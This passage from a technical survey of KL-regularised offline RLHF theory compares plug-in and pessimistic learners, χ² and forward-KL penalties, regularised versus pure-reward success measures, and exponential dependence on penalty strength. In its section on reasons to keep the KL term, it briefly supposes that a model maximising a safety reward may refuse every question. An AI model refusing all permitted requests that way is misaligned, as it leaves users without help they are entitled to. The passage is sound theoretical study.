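In the two-response example from the previous section, the KL plug-in policy chooses the overestimated rare response 69% of the time at η = 20. With half the χ²-divergence as the penalty, the plug-in policy chooses it 0.11% of the time, and the regularised loss falls from 0.49 to 0.0006.

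The simulations by Zhao and colleagues agree with the theorem. In a two-armed bandit, the loss falls at a rate close to 1/n and does not vary with the reference policy's coverage. When they reduce α in proportion to 1/n, the loss stays constant, as the formula predicts. In the linear bandit with 100 actions, the three reference policies whose losses differed clearly under KL have nearly the same loss once the sample is large. On MNIST, the difference between the two reference policies disappears sooner than it does under KL.

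### An easier target

The coverage term disappears partly because the stronger penalty changes the learner's objective. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the optimal and learned policies both staying close to the reference policy. If the optimal policy barely uses rare responses, the learner loses little by lacking information about them.

Suppose the rare response in the last example really does have a reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for the common one. The KL-regularised optimum still gives it a probability of 69% and has an average reward of 0.84. The χ²-regularised optimum still gives it a probability of 0.11% and has an average reward of 0.5006, hardly more than the reference policy's. A learner can match that optimum almost perfectly and still miss nearly all the available improvement. η would have to be about 10,000 for the χ²-regularised optimum to give the rare response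 a probability of one half, and the required sample size, which is proportional to η, would then be 500 times larger.

The same trade-off connects the theorem to the one for χPO. A comparison policy with average density ratio C pays a χ² penalty of (C − 1)/(2η). Adding this to the loss bound with α = 1 shows that the learned policy's true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

(η/2)·E_ref[Δ²] + (C − 1)/(2η).

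The best η makes this √((C − 1)·E_ref[Δ²]), which falls as 1/√n and depends on coverage again. The bound therefore lacks a coverage term because it is stated for the χ²-regularised objective, and whether that is an advantage depends on which measure of success matters.

### Forward KL still uses pessimism

Some penalties, such as forward KL, are weaker than the usual KL penalty at large density ratios. The forward KL penalty is (1/η)·KL(π_ref‖π), which corresponds to f(w) = −log w. It heavily penalises a policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy produces, but does little to stop it from greatly increasing the probability of a rare response. The optimal policy is π_ref(a)/(η·(λ − r(a))), where λ exceeds the largest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

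The table compares the plug-in policies in the example with the overestimated response at η = 20.

| Penalty | f″(w) | Probability of the overestimated response |
|---|---|---|
| Half the χ²-divergence | 1 | 0.11% |
| KL | 1/w | 69% |
| Forward KL | 1/w² | 90% |

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the first fast rate for this objective. Its algorithm, FKL-PCB, makes the same kind of deduction as KL-PCB, replaces negative estimates with zero, and optimises the forward-KL objective. If the overestimated response has a single rating, FKL-PCB lowers its estimate to zero and chooses it about one time in 100,000.

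The correlation argument behind KL-PCB does not work here, because the error term can rise or fall along the path from the true reward to the estimate. The new proof compares the learned and optimal policies directly. Let g = r − r̂ be the amount by which the lowered estimate falls short of the true reward, and let z = 2η·(π*/π_ref)·g. Then the loss is at most

(1/η)·E_ref[z − log(1 + z)].

When the confidence bound holds, z is never negative and the expression inside the average is at most z²/2. The loss is therefore at most 2η·E_π*[(π*/π_ref)·g²], which falls as 1/n. If the learner overrates a response, z is negative, and the expression grows without limit as z approaches −1.

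The resulting sample size is of order η·C*·D²_π*·log N/ε. The guarantee for KL-PCB has the same form without the density ratio C*. The extra C* reflects how sharply a forward-KL policy can react to reward errors on rare responses. Zhao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least order η·SA/ε samples when the S prompts and A actions share no features. Their hard problems use a uniform reference policy, so the lower bound does not show whether the extra coverage factor is necessary. It also does not rule out a fast rate for the forward-KL plug-in policy, although Zhao and colleagues' proof would not provide one.

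## Does success mean reward alone, or reward minus the KL penalty?

Theorists disagree less about the KL penalty than they appear to, because they score policies either by reward alone or by reward minus the penalty. The table groups the main results by measure.

| Result | Learner | Suboptimality measured in | Rate | Data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pessimistic maximum likelihood | True reward | 1/√n | The comparison policy |
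| Huang and colleagues | χPO | True reward | 1/√n | The comparison policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Adversarial reward, or DPO with a supervised loss | True reward | 1/√n | The comparison policy |
| Xiong and colleagues | KL penalty with a confidence bound | Regularised objective | 1/√n | The comparison policy |
| Zhao, Ye and colleagues | Plug-in | Regularised objective | 1/n | All policies |
| Wu and colleagues | Plug-in | Regularised objective | 1/n | The reference policy |
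| Zhao and colleagues | KL-PCB | Regularised objective | 1/n | The regularised optimum |

Every fast rate in the table is for the regularised objective. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work used KL penalties to aid optimisation but still measured unregularised reward, for which the optimal sample size is of order 1/ε². The fast rate for the plug-in policy therefore does not contradict the slower rate in Zhu and colleagues' lower bound.

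The choice of measure also affects how much data the learner needs, because the regularised optimum spreads probability over several actions. In the bound from *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), this adds a factor equal to the number of actions.

### Converting regularised error into reward error

Let J′(π) be the expected true reward, so that J(π) = J′(π) − KL(π‖π_ref)/η. For any comparison policy π and learned policy π̂,

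J′(π) − J′(π̂) = J(π) − J(π̂) + (1/η)·[KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)].

The difference J(π) − J(π̂) is at most the regularised suboptimality of π̂, because no policy has a higher J than π*. The last KL term only lowers the right-hand side, so the bound can omit it. If the density ratio of π never exceeds C, then KL(π‖π_ref), the average of the log ratio, is at most log C. Hence

J′(π) − J′(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + log(C)/η.

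The term log(C)/η accounts for the reward that the regularised optimum loses by staying near the reference policy. More data cannot reduce this term.

At η = 1 this loss can be very large. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.1 to a response with reward 1 and 0.9 to a response with reward 0. The regularised optimum chooses the better response only 23% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.77 lower than that of a policy that always chooses it. The untrained reference policy's expected reward is 0.9 lower, but its regularised suboptimality is only 0.059. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a general bound of this kind for multi-step problems. In a bandit, the corresponding bound is η/8, so when the penalty is strong (small η), even a policy trained on no data has low regularised suboptimality.

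The learner can guarantee a pure-reward error of at most ε by keeping the regularised suboptimality and the log(C)/η term to at most ε/2 each. Setting η = 2·log(C)/ε achieves this for the second term. The penalty must therefore weaken as ε shrinks, and a bound of order η/ε becomes one of order log(C)/ε².

Liu describes the same effect when the reference policy is uniform over A actions. With an effective horizon of H steps, the regularised and unregularised optimal values differ by at most H·log(A)/η. Reaching accuracy ε then requires η of about H·log(A)/ε, so the sample size again scales as 1/ε².

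Liu and colleagues build the conversion into their theorem by setting η = √n. Their bound on the pure-reward gap includes the comparison policy's KL divergence divided by √n. For C = 10, this term falls to 0.05 at about 2,100 comparisons, where η is 46.

### The numbers for C = 10 and ε = 0.1

With these values, η = 2·log(10)/0.1 ≈ 46. Wu and colleagues' plug-in bound contains the factor exp(2η), which equals C^(4/ε), or 10⁴⁰. A pessimistic bound of order C/ε² is 1,000 before including factors for the dimension and the reward range.

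The linear bounds from earlier sections allow a closer comparison, because both use the same confidence radius w_n. Suppose the reference policy supplies both responses in every comparison, and let the baseline v be its average feature vector. For large n, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the comparison policy's feature norm to √((C − 1)/2). Pessimistic maximum likelihood then loses at most 2·w_n·√((C − 1)/2). With the unspecified constant in w_n set to 1, an error of ε requires

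n = 2·(C − 1)·(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²).

The plug-in policy's regularised suboptimality is at most (η/4)·exp(η)·w_n². The table uses d = 10, δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1. For the theorem of Wu and colleagues, it also uses a thousand candidate rewards.

| Guarantee | η | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, theorem of Wu and colleagues | 46 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Plug-in, linear bound | 46 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
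| Plug-in, linear bound with the best η | 24 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | None | 600,000 |

The third row allots 0.096 of the error allowance to the term log(C)/η and only 0.004 to the regularised suboptimality. This split is better than an even one because the plug-in bound grows exponentially with η.

In two-response problems with C = 10, a sharper conversion could at best roughly halve the bound on the loss, because the regularised optimum's worst-case loss is 1.10/η. Even a learner that knew the rewards exactly would therefore need η of at least 11 to guarantee a loss below 0.1 on every such problem. At η = 11, exp(η) is about 60,000 and exp(2η) about 3.6 billion.

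The conversion increases the sample size much less for methods with a confidence bound. Xiong and colleagues' guarantee does not contain η, so raising η shrinks log(C)/η without increasing the rest of the bound. KL-PCB's sample size is proportional to η, and after the conversion it is of order log(C)/ε², multiplied by its coverage coefficient and log N. However, that coefficient measures coverage of the regularised optimum at η = 46, which may favour much rarer responses than the comparison policy does.

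### Rare responses account for the gap

These figures compare upper bounds, so they do not prove that the plug-in policy fails. A KL-regularised policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most exp(η). Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, this multiplier is also at most one over the reference probability.

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among ten responses, this second limit is 10 at every η. Replacing exp(η) with 10 reduces the plug-in requirement at η = 46 to about 770,000 comparisons, close to the 600,000 for pessimistic maximum likelihood. Liu finds that the plug-in policy also has no exponential factor in multi-step problems where the learner can sample every state and action equally often, and that it matches the optimal 1/ε² rate there after conversion.

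Language models are far from this favourable case. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half, the whole response has probability about 10⁻³⁰, so the limit from exp(46), about 10²⁰, is the smaller of the two. Proving that the plug-in policy itself fails requires a specific problem on which it does badly, such as the one Liu constructs for offline data and weak penalties.

### Reasons to count the KL term

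Xiong and colleagues argue that a good generative model needs diverse outputs that stay faithful to its original training, and that a policy maximising reward alone sacrifices both. For example, a model that maximises a safety reward may refuse every question. They also give the example of a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a reward equal to the horizontal coordinate. The KL-regularised optimum shifts the mixture to the right by an amount proportional to η, while without a penalty the outputs would move right indefinitely.

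The argument from diversity has a mathematical basis. Expected reward is linear in the policy, so it cannot favour a mixture of two equally good responses over always giving one of them. Valuing variety for its own sake requires a nonlinear term. But the KL penalty preserves the reference policy's diversity, which may be low. If the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the penalty favours always giving the first response (a KL divergence of 0.01) over giving each half the time (1.61).

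A Bayesian argument also favours including the KL penalty. If the reference policy is a prior and exp(η·r) is a likelihood, the regularised optimum is the posterior distribution. Liu cites work that interprets RLHF this way and shows that finding a nearly optimal regularised policy is equivalent to learning this posterior accurately. On this view, a deterministic policy that maximises reward fails at the task, just as an estimate that ignores the prior would. The argument depends on the reference policy being a good prior, but developers usually choose it because it is the model they have.

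A third reason is that the reward may be wrong. At η = 46, the KL penalty for always giving a response with a reference probability of one in a million is 0.30. If the learner overestimates that response's reward by less than 0.30, the estimate minus the penalty is still below the true reward. But this protects against errors in the estimated reward, and the theorems compute regularised suboptimality with the true reward. Estimation error is therefore a reason to train with the penalty, but not to include it in the measure of success. To justify including it, one would also have to claim that even the reward fitted to unlimited comparisons would miss something that matters.

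The penalty may also give little protection against errors in the estimated reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that it does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Restricting the reference policy to responses with an error above t gives a KL divergence of log(1/p), where p is its original probability of producing such responses. With heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the policy can gain more estimated reward than it loses to the penalty. Bounded linear rewards rule out unlimited gains of this kind, but not smaller overestimates.

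*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an additional correction for reward uncertainty. If the learner's belief about a reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is μ − ησ²/2. The deduction ησ²/2 is separate from the KL penalty, but its size depends on the KL coefficient, and it grows as the KL penalty weakens. With σ = 0.1, the deduction is 0.005 at η = 1 and 0.23 at η = 46.

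### Reasons to count reward alone

Others treat the KL term as a training tool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes its algorithmic role as that of a trust-region penalty. Without the penalty, the text says, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses. If the KL term is a training tool, it should be judged by the true reward of the policy that training produces.

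*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting it. It also says the penalty is not intrinsic to RLHF and cites two 2025 reports of successful large-scale training without it. One used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. Such rewards don't have the errors that come from fitting a model to sparse comparisons, so this success is weak evidence about learned rewards. But it suggests that developers are willing to drop the penalty when they trust the reward, which would be odd if staying close to the original model were part of their goal.

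The way developers set the penalty supports the same conclusion. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that they often adjust its coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The coefficient then reflects how far the policy has moved, and would only by coincidence also measure how much reward a unit of divergence is worth.

People who use a trained model see its responses but not the reference policy's probabilities. If two developers start from different reference policies and end up with identical models, users get the same responses, yet the models can have different regularised scores. Users who want variety could judge it from the responses alone.

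Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study a case where the users' loss is directly observable. A writing assistant drafts an email, the user corrects it, and the cost is the edit distance between the two versions. The stated goal is to minimise the total cost of edits, with no KL term, but their main analysis follows the RLHF literature and compares policies by edit cost plus a KL penalty. In an appendix, they acknowledge that only the unregularised cost matters in many practical settings, and they define a suboptimality measure for it. Reward given up to stay near the reference policy means more corrections for the user.

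## What happens as the KL penalty gets weaker

To achieve high true reward, a learner has to weaken the KL penalty, and the plug-in policy's guarantee then requires exponentially more data. Proving that the policy needs this much data requires both the best rate any learner can reach at each η and a problem on which the plug-in policy does much worse than that rate. In this section, the reference policy supplies the data and the loss is regularised suboptimality.

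### The best possible rate at each η

Ji and colleagues find the best rate for bandits with S prompts and A actions that share no features. Their learner is a version of KL-PCB with the count-based deduction from the opening section. Up to logarithmic factors, its loss is at most the smaller of

η·SAC*/n and √(SAC*/n).

The two expressions both equal 1/η when η = √(n/(SAC*)). For smaller η, the reward errors are too small to move the policy far, and the curvature of the KL term gives the fast rate. For larger η, the penalty has little effect, and the rate is again the slow rate of an ordinary bandit.

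The table compares this with the plug-in rate η·exp(η)·log N/n for one prompt, A = 20 actions, C* = 5 and n = 10,000. It sets log N to A, because the number of reward functions on unrelated actions grows exponentially with A, and omits constants and other logarithmic factors.

| η | Pessimistic rate | Plug-in rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 440 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 6 × 10¹¹ |

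Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than logarithmic factors. For a strong penalty, their hard problems have many actions, each with a reward of either 0.5 + Δ or 0.5 − Δ. If Δ is of order √(A/n), the n/A ratings per action are too few to determine which reward an action has. Each mistake adds about ηΔ²/A to the learner's loss, so a learner that is wrong about a constant fraction of the actions loses about ηA/n in total.

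When the penalty is weak, the hard problems have several equally good actions. Suppose 10 of 30 actions are equally good and the reference policy is uniform. The regularised optimum spreads its probability evenly over all ten, however weak the penalty, so C* is only 3. An unregularised learner could choose just one of them, with a density ratio of 30. C* can therefore be low even when the learner has to distinguish many actions, which is why the weak-penalty rate contains a factor A that the unregularised rate √(C*/n) lacks.

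### Equal data on every action

These lower bounds apply to every learner, so they do not separate the plug-in policy from the pessimistic one. With equal amounts of data on every action, the two perform equally well up to constants and logarithms. Liu proves that with N samples of every state and action, the plug-in policy's loss is at most of order

min{√(H³/N), ηH³/N},

where H is the effective number of steps. No algorithm does better once N is large enough. The bound has the same two regimes as the bandit result, and it does not depend on the reference policy, even if that policy gives some actions a tiny probability. In Liu's simulations with H = 40 and four penalty strengths, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of this formula as N rose from 100 to 30 million.

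A low reference probability is therefore harmless if the learner has enough samples of the action. It becomes a problem when the reference policy also collects the data, because actions that policy rarely chooses then have few ratings.

### An example with many rare actions

Suppose the reference policy gives probability 1/2 to a safe action with a reward of exactly 0.9 and splits the rest equally among n rare actions. Each rare action's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so these rewards average 0.5. The learner has n ratings. The safe action's reward is known, but each rare action has only half a rating on average.

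For each rare action, the number of 1s and the number of 0s are approximately independent Poisson variables, each with mean 1/4. The probability of at least one 1 and no 0s is e^(−1/4)·(1 − e^(−1/4)) = 0.172, so about 17% of the rare actions have an estimated reward of 1. Their combined reference probability is 0.086.

At η = 30, the plug-in policy multiplies the odds of these actions against the safe one by exp(30 × 0.1) = 20.1. The odds become 0.086 × 20.1/0.5 = 3.46, so the policy chooses an overrated action 78% of the time. The optimal policy chooses any rare action about six times in a million. The plug-in policy's average true reward is 0.59, below the reference policy's 0.70, and its regularised suboptimality is 0.34.

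More data does not help if the number of rare actions grows with n, because n cancels out. The table shows how the losses depend on η. Unrated actions have an estimated reward of zero. The pessimistic learner uses the deduction of Ji and colleagues at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and replaces negative lower bounds with zero.

| η | Plug-in probability of overrated actions | Plug-in loss | Pessimistic loss | Reference policy's loss |
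|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.34 | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.42 | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.19 |

At η = 20 and above, the plug-in policy is clearly worse than a policy that learned nothing. The pessimistic learner does well because it deducts 7.2 from the estimated reward of an action with a single rating, far more than the whole reward range, and only 0.10 from that of the safe action.

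With a strong penalty, pessimism matters less and can do harm. At η = 1, the optimal policy still chooses rare actions 40% of the time. The algorithm of Ji and colleagues does not replace negative lower bounds with zero, and without that step the pessimistic learner almost never chooses the rare actions in its data. Its loss is then 0.29, seven times that of the plug-in policy.

The pessimistic learner succeeds at η = 30 because the optimal policy puts little probability on the rare actions. The average D² under π*, which determines KL-PCB's general guarantee, is only 2.1 at η = 30 and n = 10,000. The worst-case rate of Ji and colleagues does not explain this success, because it gives no useful bound when A is as large as n.

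### Liu's theorem

Liu proves a failure of this kind for data from the reference policy. A single decision leads either to a good state, which gives reward 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, which gives reward 0. With discount factor γ = 1 − 1/H, reaching the good state yields a discounted return of R = γH. The reference policy chooses the main action with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses uniformly among m rare actions. The main action reaches the good state with probability 3/4, and each rare action reaches it with probability 1/2. About n/H of the dataset's n transitions start at the decision, and m is n/H rounded up.

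By Theorem 16, if n is at least 2000H, the plug-in policy's expected regularised suboptimality is at least 0.09R whenever

ηR ≥ 4·log m and ηR ≥ k₀·log 80.

The number k₀ limits how often the data contain any one rare action. It is at least 8 and grows slightly more slowly than log m. The theorem therefore applies only when ηR is at least 35, and with a million rare actions ηR must be at least 55. The average D² under the optimal policy stays below 6 at every sample size, so the failure happens even with constant coverage of the optimum.

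The proof follows the same steps as the example:

1. With high probability, at least a tenth of the rare actions appear exactly once in the data, and at least a quarter of those reached the good state. At least m/40 rare actions therefore have the highest possible estimate, R.
2. The main action's estimate is at most 7R/8. A rare action with at least one failure has an estimate of at most R·(1 − 1/k₀), because it appears at most k₀ times.
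3. Under the conditions on η, the exponential reweighting gives the overrated actions at least half the probability. The optimal policy gives them at most exp(−ηR/4), so the loss is at least 0.105R.
4. All of this happens with probability at least 93%, which leaves an expected loss above 0.09R.

When ηR is at least 40, the second condition on η is unnecessary. The plug-in policy then fails at every sample size with n/H between 2,000 and exp(ηR/4). The upper limit is 22,000 at ηR = 40, 3.3 million at ηR = 60 and 72 billion at ηR = 100.

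The pessimistic method assigns a value of zero to a rare action with a single success, because the deduction exceeds H. The main action and the two end states are well covered, and the optimal policy spends at most 1/n of its time elsewhere. Liu bounds the loss by the total deductions along the optimal policy's path, which extends the idea behind KL-PCB's correlation argument to several steps. For fixed H, this bound goes to zero as n grows, for every η that Theorem 16 covers.

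Liu simulates this problem with H = 20 and ηR = 47.5, using 600 datasets at each of three sample sizes. The plug-in policy's mean loss is at least 5.4, on a scale where the good state is worth 19. A pessimistic learner, whose penalty differs slightly from the one in the theorems, loses at most 0.05 with 20,000 or more transitions and up to 0.41 with 2,000. For the theorems' estimator, the explicit bound at these sample sizes is at least 11.5 times the reference policy's loss. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence than the bound that pessimism works with realistic amounts of data.

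The result does not extend to strong penalties. In another of Liu's simulations, with ηH = 1/8 and good coverage, the plug-in policy loses less than two pessimistic versions. Liu does not know whether pessimism is ever necessary when the penalty is that strong. The theorem also assumes observed rewards, while a similar conjecture by Song and colleagues concerns preferences.

### Why the fast-rate theorem still holds

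The theorem of Wu and colleagues assumes a fixed set of candidate reward functions as n grows, but in the example the set grows with n. If each of the n rare actions could have an average reward of either 0.5 or 1, there are N = 2ⁿ candidates, so log N is about 0.69n. The plug-in rate η·exp(η)·log N/n is then about 2 × 10¹⁴ at η = 30 for every n, which is too large to guarantee anything.

If the number of rare actions is fixed, the plug-in policy recovers with more data. At η = 30, the rare actions' total probability falls from 78% to about 13% once each has ten ratings on average, and to less than 1% once each has twenty. Reaching these averages takes about 20 and 40 samples per rare action, respectively, far fewer than the exponential bound requires.

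With only one rare action, η must be much larger for the plug-in policy to fail. Suppose the rare action's reference probability is 1/n, so that the learner sees it once on average. With probability 24%, the learner sees it at least once and every rating of it is 1. Its estimated advantage over the safe action is then 0.1, so it receives half the probability only if exp(0.1·η) is about n, which requires η = 92 at n = 10,000 and η = 138 at n = 1,000,000. In the example with many rare actions, η = 18 is enough, because the learner always overrates some of them and their probabilities add up.

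The case of a single rare action also settles whether the exponential factor is real. Suppose the safe action has a known reward of 0.5 and the rare action's rewards are 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, as in the earlier two-response example. For any n up to exp(η/2), give the rare action a reference probability of 1/n. With probability of about 8%, every rating it has received is 1, and the plug-in policy then chooses it at least half the time. For η ≥ 20, the expected loss is above 0.025 for each of these problems, so the plug-in policy can't guarantee a smaller loss until n exceeds exp(η/2):

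| η | Samples before the plug-in policy can guarantee a loss below 0.025 |
|---|---|
| 20 | more than 22,000 |
| 30 | more than 3.3 million |
| 40 | more than 485 million |

These problems have only two actions and linear rewards with two features. The data cover the optimal policy almost perfectly, and the pessimistic rate is about √(2/n). The plug-in policy's exponential dependence on η is therefore real in the worst case, and a better proof could not remove it. With a safe reward closer to zero, the exponent approaches η, but the guaranteed loss is smaller.

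*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for learners that always choose the response with the highest estimated reward, as the plug-in policy does in the limit of no penalty. With comparisons from the reference policy, their expected loss in true reward falls exponentially with n. The proof assumes that, under every candidate reward function, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

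Linear rewards usually violate that margin assumption. If two weight vectors favour different responses to a prompt, gradually changing one into the other produces a tie, so a convex set of weights can have such a margin only if all its members agree on the best response. The exponential rate also depends on the candidate set and the reference policy, both of which Kang keeps fixed as n grows. If a response instead has a reference probability of 1/n, the data contain about the same small number of comparisons involving it, however large n is.

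### Several steps

The exponential factor can grow much faster in problems with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* studies Q-learning, which updates its estimate of an action's long-term value after each recorded transition. With H steps, S states and A actions, the two versions of the algorithm need the following numbers of transitions, up to logarithmic factors:

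| Version | Transitions for a loss of ε |
|---|---|
| Without pessimism | η·exp(ηH(H+1))·H⁸·SAC*/ε |
| With pessimism | η·H⁷·SAC*/ε |

At η = 1, the exponential factor is about 160,000 for three steps and 10¹³ for five. It comes from comparing the learned policy with the optimal one at every step. When L steps remain, values lie between 0 and L, and the two policies' probabilities for an action can differ by a factor of up to exp(2ηL). Multiplying these factors for L = 1 to H gives exp(ηH(H+1)). Some of the factors arise when errors in later values affect earlier ones, and the rest arise when the proof converts value errors into a loss.

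Pessimism removes both sources. If the estimated values never exceed the true ones, the proof can bound each step's error under the optimal policy, without switching to the learned policy.

Setting η to about 1/H² keeps the exponential factor small but leaves little to learn, because the reference policy is already nearly optimal for the regularised objective. With H = 10 and η = 1/110, the factor is e, and the reference policy is within 0.44 of the best regularised value in a problem where the total reward can reach 10.

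No one has proved that the exponent must grow as H². For text generation it probably doesn't, because each token leads to a known next state. Liu shows that with such deterministic transitions and rewards of at most 1 per step, the optimal policy produces a whole sequence at most exp(ηH) times as often as the reference policy does. If the complete response gets a single reward between 0 and 1, the limit is exp(η), as in a bandit.

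With random transitions, the ratio can be unbounded, but Liu proves that the reference policy still partly covers the optimal one. An event with probability p under the optimal policy has probability at least exp(−2.75ηH)·p^(1+6ηH) under the reference policy. At ηH = 0.1, an event with probability 1% under the optimal policy has probability at least about 0.05% under the reference policy.

### Penalty strengths in practice

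Exponential factors matter only if developers use large values of η. The relevant quantity is η times the range of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling η. Papers usually report the coefficient β = 1/η.

With learned reward models, η is often between 10 and 33. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses β = 0.05 for two of its models and 0.1 for the other two, and finds in one test that 0.03 gives a higher score than 0.05. It warns that coefficients are not directly comparable between PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms that apply the penalty differently. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also uses β = 0.05, with rewards rescaled by their running standard deviation. If the rescaled rewards span four standard deviations, η times their range is 80.

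*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varies β from 0.1 to 0.002 in an online version of DPO, which corresponds to η from 10 to 500. The highest "Gold" rating, which stands in for true quality, rises from 357 at the strongest penalty to 1,122 at the weakest. Developers therefore have a practical reason to weaken the penalty.

The weakest penalties occur with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β, or η = 25 with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, and treats β = 1 as a stress test. According to *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), later work reduced β to 0.001 and sometimes removed the penalty. *AGPO* (2026) compares β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on math problems and gets the best results without a penalty, although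 performance drops if training continues too long.

The values for learned rewards matter more here because rule-based rewards have no estimation error. Even if learned rewards only range from 0 to 1, at η = 20 exp(η) is about 485 million and the plug-in policy in the many-actions example already does worse than the reference policy. The offline guarantee of Wu and colleagues is informative near η = 1, the value in their main simulations, but these developers choose a far weaker penalty.

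The nominal η can overstate how far a trained model moves, because training often stops before the policy reaches the optimum for the estimated reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning of language models, describes runs in which the reward and the KL divergence keep rising while performance on held-out tasks falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a β of at least 0.001 and, if the problem persists, a stronger penalty or earlier stopping. Stopping early limits the damage from overrated responses, but the theorems don't account for this because they apply only to the policy that fully optimises the estimated objective.

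## What happens when the reference policy did not produce the data

In the last section's failures, the reference policy supplied the data, which is the best case for a KL penalty. But developers often train on comparisons that someone else collected from other models. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that some papers assume the responses come from the reference policy, while others allow a different source. In one of their experiments, they fine-tune Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models.

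In the proof for the plug-in policy, the KL penalty limits the squared reward error under the intermediate policies to at most exp(η) times the error under the reference policy, but the learner controls only the error on the data. If a different behaviour policy collected the data, the proof needs a second factor, the largest ratio of the reference policy's probabilities to the behaviour policy's. Strengthening the penalty brings exp(η) closer to 1 but does not change this second factor.

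### Which theorems assume that the two coincide

Ji and colleagues assume for simplicity that the reference policy is also the behaviour policy. The fast rates for KL-PCB and for its forward-KL version by Zhao and colleagues rest on the same assumption. The two-stage method of Zhao, Ye and colleagues also starts with responses from the reference policy.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* allows any behaviour policy for its versions with and without pessimism, but the data must cover every action that the reference policy can take in the states that the optimal policy visits. This holds automatically when the reference policy collects the data.

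Liu proves separate theorems for data from the reference policy and for data from an arbitrary fixed distribution. His pessimistic bounds still hold when some actions are missing from the data, but with an extra term proportional to how often the optimal policy chooses those actions. This helps only if the reference policy rarely chooses the missing actions. Wu and colleagues also allow comparisons from any source, and their coefficient C measures the mismatch.

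### The four-action instance with a KL penalty

In the four-action instance of Zhu and colleagues, only one comparison links the two bad actions, a₁ and a₂, to a₃, and the best action, a₄, never appears in the data. The labeller gets that comparison wrong with probability 27%, and when this happens the estimate overrates both bad actions by 2.36.

Suppose the reference policy matches the data, so that it chooses a₁ and a₂ each about half the time, a₃ with probability 1/(2n), and a₄ never. The table compares this policy with a uniform reference policy when the labeller has made the mistake. It leaves out the small error in the second weight, which vanishes as n grows.

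| η | Plug-in loss, uniform reference, any large n | Plug-in loss, matching reference, n = 10,000 | Plug-in loss, matching reference, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00009 | 0.0000009 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.0011 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 0.0006 |

With the matching reference, the plug-in and optimal policies both give a₃ a probability that shrinks as 1/n when η is fixed, so the loss goes to zero. With the uniform reference, a₃ and a₄ keep half of the reference probability at every n, so the same error still causes a large loss. If the labeller answers correctly, the loss under the uniform reference at η = 1 is 0.02, and the average over both answers is about 0.18.

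A matching reference gives this protection only while η stays fixed. The optimal policy raises the odds of a₃ against the bad actions by a factor of roughly exp(0.9η). At η = 10 and n = 10,000, the optimal policy chooses a₃ 37% of the time, while the plug-in policy almost never does.

To compute the coefficient C in the plug-in theorem, Wu and colleagues take a pair's probability in the data to be the product of the two responses' frequencies. For the matching reference, C is 1 if the two responses appear in random order. For the uniform reference, it is infinite because the data lack a₄. Even a reference policy that is uniform over a₁, a₂ and a₃ has C = 4n²/9, or about 44 million at n = 10,000. The required number of comparisons is proportional to C, so for this policy it grows faster than the dataset.

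For linear rewards a finer coefficient is available. Let V be the covariance of the features under the reference policy, averaged over prompts, and let κ be the smallest number for which κΣ/2 is at least V in every direction. The earlier linear bound for the plug-in policy then becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/4)·exp(η)·κ·w_n².

When the reference policy generates both responses in every pair, κ is 1 for large n. It is also close to 1 in the four-action instance with the matching reference. With the uniform reference, κ is n/2, which cancels the 1/n in w_n², so the bound does not shrink as n grows. κ is still finite here, unlike C, because the linear model relates a₄ to actions that appear in the data.

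### What a lower confidence bound does in each case

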